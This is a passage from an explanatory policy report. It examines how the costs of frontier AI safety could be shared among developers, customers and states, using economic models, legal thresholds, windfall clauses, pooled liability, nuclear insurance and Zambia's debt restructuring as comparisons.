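This probably explains why floors never reduce safety in Tsoy's model. A floor below the target changes nothing, because the firms would have filled the gap anyway. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist normally adds 0.25 however little it receives. Only the legal floor forces it to fill the gap, and this allows the developer to stop working. Tsoy attributes the difference more generally to the earlier paper's cost curves and to the fact that it doesn't model competition and bargaining directly. A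 regulator considering a weak rule would therefore want to know whether companies already compensate when their supplier's model becomes less safe.

The provider may still do too little, because the fees give it only part of what its safety work saves the firms. Suppose the provider and each firm have equal bargaining power, the firms pay flat subscriptions, and the usefulness of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of its quantity. If the firms also invest, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates its own fee and ignores the benefit to the others.

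A moderate floor for the provider can therefore raise the whole industry's profit. A strict floor reduces profits, and firms might stop using the model or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and studies everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, so the result provides little evidence about a developer whose model might cause a disaster.

### Compute taken from customers or from research

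A developer can also shift the burden to its customers by giving them less computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The reference laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff period without reducing customers' services over that period by more than 11.5 percent. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

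Customers lose services whether the compute is taken from them or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves capability research on schedule. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the takeoff ends. The delay also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so a unit of compute taken from research reduces risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

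The comparison depends on how much of that freed compute can serve customers. Customers lose more from a delay if they stand to receive more of it.

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff | Risk reduction per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | The same, if research gives up compute | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Research |

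The two sources of funding for the extra safety work are equally good if customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of customers' compute. When customers fund the work at a constant rate, they keep 35.2 percent of compute during the takeoff. Giving them 95 percent afterwards raises the value of their services by 64 percent (√(0.95/0.352) ≈ 1.64), while giving them 45 percent raises it by 13 percent. At 63.5 percent, the rise is 34 percent, which is the level at which the two sources are equal.

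At that constant rate, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the laboratory does most of the safety work early, using more than a third of its compute for safety at first and returning to 5 percent halfway through the capability gains. Early work protects against more of the danger because more of it is still ahead, and customers lose less because the models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, safety work done with compute taken from customers reduces it to 14 percent.

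The advice to take compute from customers is less secure than these figures suggest. If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5 percent of their services, research becomes the better source even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Research also becomes the better source if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at the start. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. This supports taking the compute from research, but the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share may be below 64 percent.

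Gan's model also has no prices, so it can't show who bears the cost in money. Regulation doesn't change the laboratory's stock of compute, and the model represents a rival only through the 12-month deadline. In the baseline, the danger disappears when the takeoff ends. The starting risk of 75 percent is an assumption, as in Gan's paper on racing laboratories.

A rough calculation suggests that customers would bear nearly all of the cost if every developer cut the share of its compute that serves them. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens, the units in which developers sell text, is just above one, so a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by slightly more than 1 percent. Suppose the elasticity is 1.1 and every developer cuts its customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent. The price per token would have to rise by about 25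 percent to match demand to the smaller supply, and the developers' revenue would fall by only about 2 percent. A developer that made the cut alone would probably lose more, because its customers could go elsewhere.

### Legal thresholds as cost-sharing rules

A law that applies only to developers above a certain size also divides a burden, usually by placing all of it on those developers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents.

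Illinois sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York, and notes that several of the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

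The duties differ more than the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that only Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would therefore qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor by about April.

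Suppose a large developer's audit and other duties cost $10 million a year, and three frontier developers each earn a 10 percent profit on revenue before this cost. These figures are invented.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line | Far above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the previous year | $499m | $501m | $5bn |
| Cost of a large developer's duties | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
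| Profit after this cost | $49.9m | $40.1m | $490m |

An extra $2 million of revenue that takes a developer past the $500 million threshold reduces its profit by nearly $10 million. The developer would need $600 million of revenue to earn the same profit as it would at $500 million, so it might delay a sale until the next year. This should matter little to a company that doubles its revenue every year, because it would grow from $500 million to $600 million in about three months. A slower-growing company has more reason to stay below the threshold. The law could reduce this incentive by making the audit's scope grow with revenue.

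*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) finds similar behaviour around a legal threshold for openness. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, so a developer may save money by making its model more open. In the paper's analysis, a developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1 and pays a penalty if it falls below the threshold. In some cases, the developer's best choice is exactly the threshold level.

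Lawmakers can draft a threshold to prevent some kinds of avoidance. Illinois counts the compute used to modify a model as well as the original training run, so a developer that trains a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and later adds 0.4 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporate group still faces the heavier duties. However, an independent laboratory with billions from investors but few sales can avoid them.

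### Do compliance costs protect the largest developers?

Critics of AI safety laws often argue that these laws protect the leading companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a developer needs auditors, safety staff and written procedures whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, so some small companies leave the market or never enter it. The leading companies can then gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance.

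The newsletter AI Central applies this argument to the White House Accord. It says the six signatories already have the controls the Accord describes, but mid-sized competitors, independent researchers and developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) would have to build them from scratch if Congress made the Accord law. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

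AI Central gives no figures for what compliance costs companies of different sizes. The invented example shows that a fixed cost can take ten times as large a share of revenue from one regulated company as from another, but whether this matters depends on the real cost. An audit costing 2 percent of revenue might be tolerable, but Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on building evaluation capacity, which would be 40 percent of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold. The law doesn't require spending on that scale, but smaller companies face the risk that regulators or courts will come to treat what the richest developers do as the minimum for everyone.

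The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. This addresses much of AI Central's complaint, because most independent researchers and many open-weight developers would be below the compute threshold, the revenue threshold or both. But the exemption doesn't help mid-sized developers that have just crossed the thresholds, and these may be the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

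An exemption may also protect a small company less than it appears to. Its business customers may insist on an audit even if the law doesn't require one, or its supplier may leave it more of the safety work, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Exempting a company also doesn't make its models safer. In the joint testing example, Small has 10 percent of the revenue but causes 40 percent of the risk.

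Leading companies that call for regulation may want to exclude competitors, or, as Laufer and colleagues suggest, they may want binding rules because they can't otherwise trust one another's promises. The reactions of companies just above the threshold might help to distinguish the two motives. Many of these companies should also support the rules if the main effect is to make promises believable, but they have the most to lose if the main effect is to impose fixed costs.

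## Side payments and pooled liability

Prices and supply contracts can shift a safety cost without anyone discussing it in the safety talks. The parties can also shift it deliberately through side payments, which give money, access or another benefit to a party whose burden is too heavy. This allows one party to carry out a safety measure while another bears the cost.

In the testing example, equal shares of $45 million fail because the programme is worth only $20 million to Small. Suppose Large offers Small $30 million if it signs.

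| | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with equal shares | $55m | $15m | –$25m |
| Side payment | –$30m | $0 | +$30m |
| Gain after the side payment | $25m | $15m | $5m |

All three developers now gain. Any transfer between $25 million and $55 million would leave both Large and Small better off than with no programme, so they still have to bargain over the amount. A transfer of $30 million produces the same net payments as the benefit rule, but every developer officially pays the same fee, which may matter if members insist on equal status. The offer works only if Small would lose the test results by refusing. If it could get the results without joining, it would want at least $45 million, its entire fee.

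A side payment can also move safety work to whoever does it most cheaply. Suppose an agreement requires Large to reduce a shared risk at a cost of $20 million, and Small could achieve the same reduction for $5 million. If Large pays Small $10 million to do it, Large saves $10 million and Small earns $5 million.

### When paying doesn't work

Money is a poor substitute for a strategic lead, so a government that fears military inferiority would want something that restores its position, such as the technology itself or a say in how its rival uses it. The rival would then be giving away part of the advantage the deal was supposed to protect.

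Large's promise to pay may also not be credible, because of the hold-up problem. Once Small has paid its $45 million fee, Large saves $30 million by breaking its word. If Large pays first, Small can keep the money and refuse to sign. A third party could hold the $30 million and release it when Small pays, which would solve the problem for a single transfer. Payments for ten years of restraint are harder to secure, because a developer can't recover lost time.

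Payment can also reward threats. Suppose Large offers $10 million to any developer that abandons a dangerous project. A developer could spend $2 million making a project it never wanted to build look serious, then abandon it for a net gain of $8 million. A developer that never considered such a project would get nothing. Large could pay only for projects that existed before it made the offer, but developers that expected an offer would start projects before it came.

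### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds this promise to an earlier model of an AI race.

In the model, each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system avoids disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A firm that wins without a disaster gets 1, and every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a losing firm gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. When *e* is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is half as bad for the losing firm as a disaster.

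Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth no more. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses

safety = lead / *e*

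up to a maximum of 1. The clause reduces the follower's loss from coming second, because it minds a donation to a good cause less than it minds the rival keeping the money. The leader can then be safer without tempting the follower to overtake. The next table applies the paper's formulas to this example, assuming that both firms regard a donation of the whole prize as 20 percent as bad as a disaster.

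| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms gain from every pledge in the table. The leader gives up part of the prize but becomes much more likely to collect the rest. However, the follower prefers a pledge of 100 percent, while the leader prefers about 65 percent, since anything higher costs it money without making the race safer.

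Whether every firm gains depends on how much the firms dislike the donation and when they sign. In Bova and colleagues' main case, two firms sign before either knows who will lead. Both gain from pledging the entire prize if they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster without the clause, calculated from the formulas, is 23 percent. With five firms, that risk rises to 45 percent, and the firms would accept a donation they considered up to 67 percent as bad as a disaster. The race is so dangerous that they would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than donate it.

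If the firms already know who leads, there is a pledge that benefits all of them as long as the leader wouldn't be fully safe without the clause and the firms consider the donation no more than half as bad as a disaster. A leader that would be fully safe without the clause, which in the example requires a lead of at least 0.5, loses by signing.

The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, which prevents free riding but gives each firm a veto. Once the firms know their positions, the leader gains the most leverage, because any clause that benefits it also benefits the others. The leader can hold out for 65 percent when the follower wants 100.

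Courts would have to collect the money from the winner when it is richest, and Bova and colleagues recognise that the winner might even be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They call an early pledge credible because, after learning their positions, firms usually still prefer it to no clause. That gives firms a reason to stay in the agreement during the race, but not a reason for the winner to pay afterwards. After a safe victory with a 65 percent pledge, the leader could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping everything. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is easier with profits than with military power.

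### Sharing benefits between states

Leading states could offer other states a share of AI's benefits in exchange for accepting limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things they could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money from company profits or taxes. The paper suggests making these benefits conditional on following safety standards, much as the US "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

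The offer has to include something that the market doesn't already provide. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so general access to them would give a state little reason to accept limits. Subsidised computing power might give it more reason. Public commitments have been modest so far. The US, for example, pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI.

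Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities or encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model in which technology transfers narrow the gap between states and draw a trailing state into a race it would otherwise avoid. Suppose, hypothetically, that winning is worth $100 billion to the trailing state and racing costs it $20 billion. With a 10 percent chance of winning, its expected winnings are $10 billion, less than the cost of racing, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30 percent, its expected winnings rise to $30 billion and it enters for a net gain of $10 billion. To keep it out, the leader would have to offer other benefits worth more than $10 billion, on the condition that the trailing state loses them if it races.

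A leading state that offers access to a model on its own servers keeps leverage over the recipient, because it can cut off that access. If it lets the recipient download the model instead, it can't take the model back, and the recipient can keep using it after abandoning the limits. Offering money carries less direct risk, though a government could spend it on chips.

Dennis and colleagues also worry about the provider's leverage. The provider might withdraw promised benefits and leave recipients more dependent than before, or require them to use its companies' cloud services and not develop competing models. States with leverage of their own will probably get better terms. The United States has needed cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so these governments can ask for more than the poor countries that need the help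 most.

No authority above the states could enforce the exchange. The providers, or inspectors that both sides accept, would have to check that recipients follow the standards. If a provider broke its promise, a recipient could do little except stop complying with the limits.

### Covering a rival's catastrophe

Developers might also pay for accidents that their rivals cause. At present, much of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on its victims, because developers have too little insurance and might go bankrupt. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big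 Insurance Question*.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which the other frontier developers would cover whatever the responsible developer couldn't pay, each in proportion to its riskiness. Suppose Small causes $20 billion of damage and can pay only $2 billion. Large causes twice as much risk as Middle in the running example, so Large would owe $12 billion of the remaining $18 billion and Middle would owe $6 billion.

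Friedman would estimate a developer's riskiness from figures such as its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a developer that improved its safeguards without shrinking would still owe the same share. To reward caution as he intends, the formula would need some measure of safety.

One objection is that developers will take more risks if their rivals pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the responsible developer should first pay everything it can. Small then has at least as much to lose as under ordinary liability, where its losses also stop at $2 billion and the victims bear the rest. Friedman acknowledges that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less careful company buy its assets. The other developers could instead start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan.

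Friedman expects developers to monitor one another because they would share the losses. Suppose Small has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $20 billion accident, and an annual inspection would halve it. That would reduce expected losses by $60 million for Large, $30 million for Middle and $10 million for Small. If the inspection cost $50 million, Large would be willing to pay for it alone, and Middle could free-ride. If it cost $75 million, nobody would pay for it alone, although Large and Middle together would save $90 million. If Small had ten equal rivals instead of two, each would save only $9 million. Shared liability therefore gives developers a new reason to monitor one another, but they also have to divide the cost of monitoring.

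A single insurer could solve this problem, because it would receive the whole saving from each inspection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance designed to produce one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Insurance gives developers less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring more than makes up for this. Trout thinks monitoring could do so for catastrophic risks, where ordinary market pressure is weak. He works for an AI insurance company, but it didn't fund the paper.

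Shared liability gives wealthy developers a reason to demand access to their rivals' safety work, but it also gives leverage to reckless developers with few assets. In the example, Small could demand up to $90 million a year from Large and Middle before improving its safeguards, because those two would bear most of the loss from an accident. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum safeguards that each developer had to fund itself.

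A legislature would have to create the scheme, and courts would have to decide who caused the harm. Friedman notes that the threat of paying for a rival has little force if courts rarely hold developers liable. Tsalidis (2026) offers a model state bill in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability an inadequate and in some respects perverse way to govern frontier AI, and calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs.

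### How nuclear operators share losses

American nuclear operators already work under a similar system. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes its two layers. Each plant site carries $500 million of commercial liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally by reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

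The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one in California that no longer operates. A $2 billion accident would therefore cost the pool about $15.8 million per reactor. With the 5 percent surcharge the law allows, the two layers provide up to $16.3 billion for one accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that Congress has extended the authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

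If damage exceeds the limit, Congress decides whether to provide more money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage. Liability for a comparable accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy to the industry. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits AI developers' losses, so a liability limit needn't make them less careful if it is well above what they could pay and they have to carry insurance.

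The nuclear rule is simpler than Friedman's, but it rewards safety less. A careful owner pays as much per reactor as a careless one, and owners share the cost of damage above $500 million even if the owner whose reactor caused it could afford to pay more. That owner would still suffer other losses, such as the reactor itself.

Nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to about $71 million in payments, all within the first layer. That December, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* connects the institute's creation to the damage that one plant's accident did to the whole industry, as public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. This suggests that a shared reputation can lead competitors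 to monitor one another, but it is weak evidence that shared liability does.

AI developers would also have a much smaller pool. At $158 million each, three developers would raise $474 million. To match the reactors' $15 billion, each would have to promise $5 billion. A disaster that frightened investors could also leave all of them short of money at the same time.

The government can collect from reactor owners because they need its licence to operate and can't move a reactor abroad. It would need similar power over AI developers, and a clear rule about which disasters the pool covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what qualifies as an insurable "AI incident". In the example, Large could save $12 billion by persuading a court that Small's accident didn't qualify.

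## What fails without a central body or an order of priority

American reactor owners can share the cost of an accident because a law says who pays first and a regulator controls their licences. No such law or regulator covers the burdens that AI developers or states might share. This supports a pessimistic argument:

1. More than one division of the burden is defensible.
2. Each party does best under a different one.
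3. Each party knows its own costs and benefits better than the others do.
4. Nobody can bind a party that refuses.
5. The parties will therefore agree late, break their agreement, or settle on terms that follow leverage.

The rules for dividing costs and compute leave little doubt that several divisions are defensible, but not every developer may have a reason to argue over them. In the joint testing example, Middle pays $45 million whether the costs are divided with equal bargaining weights or in proportion to benefit. The choice between these rules changes only what Large and Small pay, so Middle could propose a compromise without seeming to favour itself. A division halfway between the two rules would have Large pay $80 million and Small $10 million.

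### When only one side knows what a deal is worth

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can make worthwhile deals fail, even if both parties are rational and an honest mediator helps them. Suppose Large wants to pay Small to delay a risky release. Large's benefit from the delay and Small's cost are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100 million, and each developer knows only its own figure. Large writes down an offer and Small an asking price. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they settle halfway between the two.

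Large has a reason to offer less than its benefit, and Small has a reason to ask for more than its cost. In the best-known equilibrium, wherever a deal is possible,

Large's offer = 2/3 × benefit + $8.3 million

Small's asking price = 2/3 × cost + $25 million

If a delay would benefit Large by $60 million and cost Small $40 million, Large offers $48.3 million and Small asks for $51.7 million. Because the offer is below the asking price, they make no deal and lose a joint gain of $20 million. Under this rule, they agree only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least $25 million. The delay would be worthwhile in half of all cases, but it happens in only 28 percent of them all. Because the failed deals are the less valuable ones, the parties lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain.

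No other rule does better on average in this example, as long as both parties may refuse and no outsider adds money. To bring about every worthwhile delay, an outsider would have to add an average of $16.7 million per negotiation, which is as much as those delays would be worth on average. A mediator without money or power therefore can't solve the problem, but a central body could by making both parties take part. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group has a veto and private information, the chance of funding a shared good can fall towards zero as the group grows.

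The problem disappears if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If Large's benefit is certainly above $60 million and Small's cost is certainly below $40 million, both gain from a fixed price of $50 million. A danger that all parties recognise as severe could make a deal clearly worthwhile, but AI developers disagree about how severe the danger is. The cost of slowing down is also hard for outsiders to see. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. How much a pause would cost Anthropic depends on the terms of those contracts, which its rivals don't know.

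### Can a few long-lived parties enforce their own terms?

Small groups sometimes manage without a court. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) argues that they can deter cheating by excluding cheaters from future deals, citing research on New York's diamond dealers and the medieval Maghribi traders. Frontier developers are also few and expect to deal with each other again.

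In the earlier example, two developers decide whether to slow down for a month. Each gains $2 million a month if both slow down. If one secretly keeps going while the other slows down, it gains $6 million a month until the other notices. After that, neither slows down again, and both gain nothing. Suppose the race has some chance of ending each month, because of a disaster or because one developer gains an unbeatable lead, and the developers don't otherwise discount the future.

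| Chance each month that the race ends | Longest time cheating can stay hidden without making it pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 months |
| 5% | 7 months |
| 10% | 3 months |
| 20% | 1 month |

If the chance is above one third, a developer gains by cheating even when its rival notices after a month. Repeated dealings can therefore replace an enforcer when the parties can see one another's conduct and expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. Developers that believe they are close to superintelligence may not expect that.

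Parties also bargain harder when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998. Large gains $15 million a year from joint testing with equal weights and $25 million under the benefit rule. If the programme lasts one year, Large would lose its entire gain by holding out for that year. If it lasts ten, Large could hold out for a year, win the better terms and gain $225 million over the remaining nine years, instead of $150 million over ten. Repeated dealings make an agreement easier to keep but harder to reach, and the division they enforce may be lopsided.

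### Zambia's default

When a government can't pay its debts, its creditors divide the losses without a central body. No bankruptcy court has power over a state and all its creditors, and no statute ranks all their claims. By custom, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank usually get their money back in full, but other creditors have to negotiate.

Zambia defaulted on its international bonds in November 2020. *Zambia*, by the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, puts the country's external debt at $20.9 billion at the end of 2022. Private lenders held 32 percent of it and other governments 30 percent. Zambia applied for relief under the Common Framework, a procedure that the Paris Club and the G20 countries had adopted in 2020 so that China and other newer lenders would negotiate alongside the older ones.

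| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Zambia asks for relief |
| December 2021 | Zambia and IMF staff agree on a loan programme |
| June 2022 | Sixteen governments form a creditor committee |
| June 2023 | The committee agrees to relief |
| October 2023 | Bondholders agree to a first deal |
| November 2023 | The committee rejects a revised version |
| March 2024 | Bondholders agree to a second deal |
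| June 2024 | Bondholders exchange their old bonds for new ones |

France and China co-chaired the committee of governments that had lent to Zambia (Paris Club, 2023). The governments settled first, so they risked giving debt relief that would help Zambia pay bondholders who had given up nothing. The Common Framework therefore required Zambia to seek "comparable treatment" from its other lenders. According to Afronomicslaw, a website on African economic law, this principle is meant to stop an official group from making outsized concessions compared with everyone else. It let the governments object to later deals, which gave them a reason to go first.

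The Common Framework doesn't reduce comparable treatment to a single number. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), bondholders prefer to take less money sooner, while Chinese lenders tend to wait longer at lower interest rates and recover all the principal. As an invented example, suppose a bondholder and a Chinese government lender have each lent $100 million. The bondholder accepts $70 million in 5 years and the government lender accepts $100 million in 15 years, both without interest.

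| Measure | Bondholder receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | $70m | $100m |
| Present value at 2% a year | $63m | $74m |
| Present value at 5% a year | $55m | $48m |

The bondholder appears to give up more by the first two measures, and the government by the last. The two payments have the same present value at a discount rate of about 3.6 percent, so who gives up more depends on the rate chosen.

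Sources told Reuters that official creditors had found Zambia's first deal with bondholders too generous. China's foreign ministry called for "common action and fair burden". The IMF approved a revised version, but the official creditors' committee rejected that too. The deal offered two levels of relief depending on how Zambia's economy performed, and CNBC Africa reported that the committee found comparable treatment in the better scenario but not in the base case. The governments could not agree on how much more the bondholders should give up, so the bondholders had no target for a new offer. According to Afronomicslaw, the bondholders' committee complained that the governments had gone far beyond their role of verifying comparability.

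Under the final deal, bondholders gave up 21.6 percent of what Zambia owed them, or about $840 million, compared with 16 percent in the rejected deal. The governments' veto delayed a settlement by about five months and, if both percentages apply to the same total, saved Zambia roughly $220 million in face value. The dispute over fairness continued, and the campaign group Debt Justice, quoted by Afronomicslaw, said bondholders would still recover over 10 percent more than public creditors.

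More than three and a half years passed between Zambia's default and its bond exchange, which supports much of the pessimistic argument. But the creditors did reach agreement, and their disagreement over fairness led to better terms for Zambia, though it also delayed the deal.

### Holdouts and the clauses that bind them

A creditor can also refuse a deal and demand full payment. Suppose ten creditors have each lent $10 million to a country that can repay only $70 million. If all accept a 30 percent loss, each gets $7 million. If nine accept and the tenth wins its full $10 million in court, the other nine get about $6.7 million each. Each creditor therefore has a reason to hold out, and if several do, the deal may collapse.

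After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors with about 7 percent of the affected bonds refused two offers to exchange them for new bonds. The largest of these creditors sued and in 2016 settled for about $4.65 billion, on far better terms than those given to creditors who had accepted the earlier offers.

Collective action clauses reduce this problem by letting a large majority of bondholders, often 75 percent by value, change a bond's terms for everyone who holds it. The Zambia External Bondholder Steering Committee's *Statement regarding OCC stance on Comparability of Treatment* (2023) lists bonds of $750 million, $1 billion and $1.25 billion. If each bond required a separate 75 percent vote, an investor could block changes to the smallest by buying slightly more than $187.5 million of it, but would need more than $750 million across all three if their holders voted together. Many newer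 bonds allow combined votes for this reason.

The clauses bind only bondholders, so banks and other lenders can still hold out. When Zambia completed its exchange, it was still talking to other commercial creditors, according to the IMF (2024).

AI developers could write a similar clause into an agreement, for example one that lets members with 75 percent of the group's compute change the terms for everyone. Large and Middle have 89 percent between them, so they could bind Small, but Large and Small have only 67 percent and couldn't bind Middle. Before signing, Small would probably want a limit on what the majority could impose on it.

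### How AI differs from sovereign debt

The comparison with Zambia's creditors works best for disputes about fairness. Like those creditors, AI developers would make different kinds of sacrifice. One might accept a three-month delay and another might share secrets, with no agreed way to compare the two. A developer that slows down first might also want a guarantee that those that join later will make comparable sacrifices.

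In other respects the creditors had an easier task than AI developers would. Their claims were legal contracts for known sums, whereas a developer's compute plan is only an intention. The creditors had also already lent the money and couldn't get it back by refusing a deal, but a developer that refuses to slow down keeps everything it has and may gain on its rivals.

Zambia's creditors also had help in deciding how much relief to provide. The final deal had to fit the debt framework that the World Bank runs with the IMF (World Bank, 2024), so the creditors mainly had to argue over each one's share. No comparable institution sets how much AI developers must slow down, so they would have to agree on the total burden as well as how to divide it.

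### What competition law allows laboratories to do

US antitrust law limits the agreements that developers can make to solve these problems. Holland & Knight explains that US courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, whatever its purpose. For a genuine collaboration, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" could fall into the first category, but a court would view a promise to fund safety research together very differently if each company set its own timetable.

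Sharing a $135 million testing bill resembles a joint research project, so it carries less legal risk than dividing 120 units of compute among three competitors, which resembles a production quota. Paying a rival to slow down might be even harder to defend than dividing compute, although both would do more than shared testing to prevent a race.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even unfounded fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation. He lists possible projects, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling compute for safety work and pausing if a model breaches a safety threshold. He suggests that the US government consider clearer guidance from regulators and laws modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research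 and Production Act offers only partial protection.

Congress could create an antitrust safe harbour for pacing agreements, perhaps limited to those with public terms, an expiry date and an agency's approval. These conditions would make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. But a safe harbour wouldn't bind a developer that refuses to join. A law that limits every developer directly would bind them all, and it would remove the need for an antitrust exemption because companies that obey a legal limit don't need to agree among themselves.

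### The United States and China

No authority above the United States and China can impose such a limit on both. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that this reasoning would change if China were willing to cooperate, and proposes a working group to find out whether it is.

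It also discussed an online post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which many observers read as a statement of Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked both sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked the United States to show that any rules would bind its own companies. The first condition is harder to meet because each government may suspect the other of using safety proposals to slow a rival. The Center for American Progress thought the second was mostly met already, since US models face more restrictions at home than Chinese open-weight ones.

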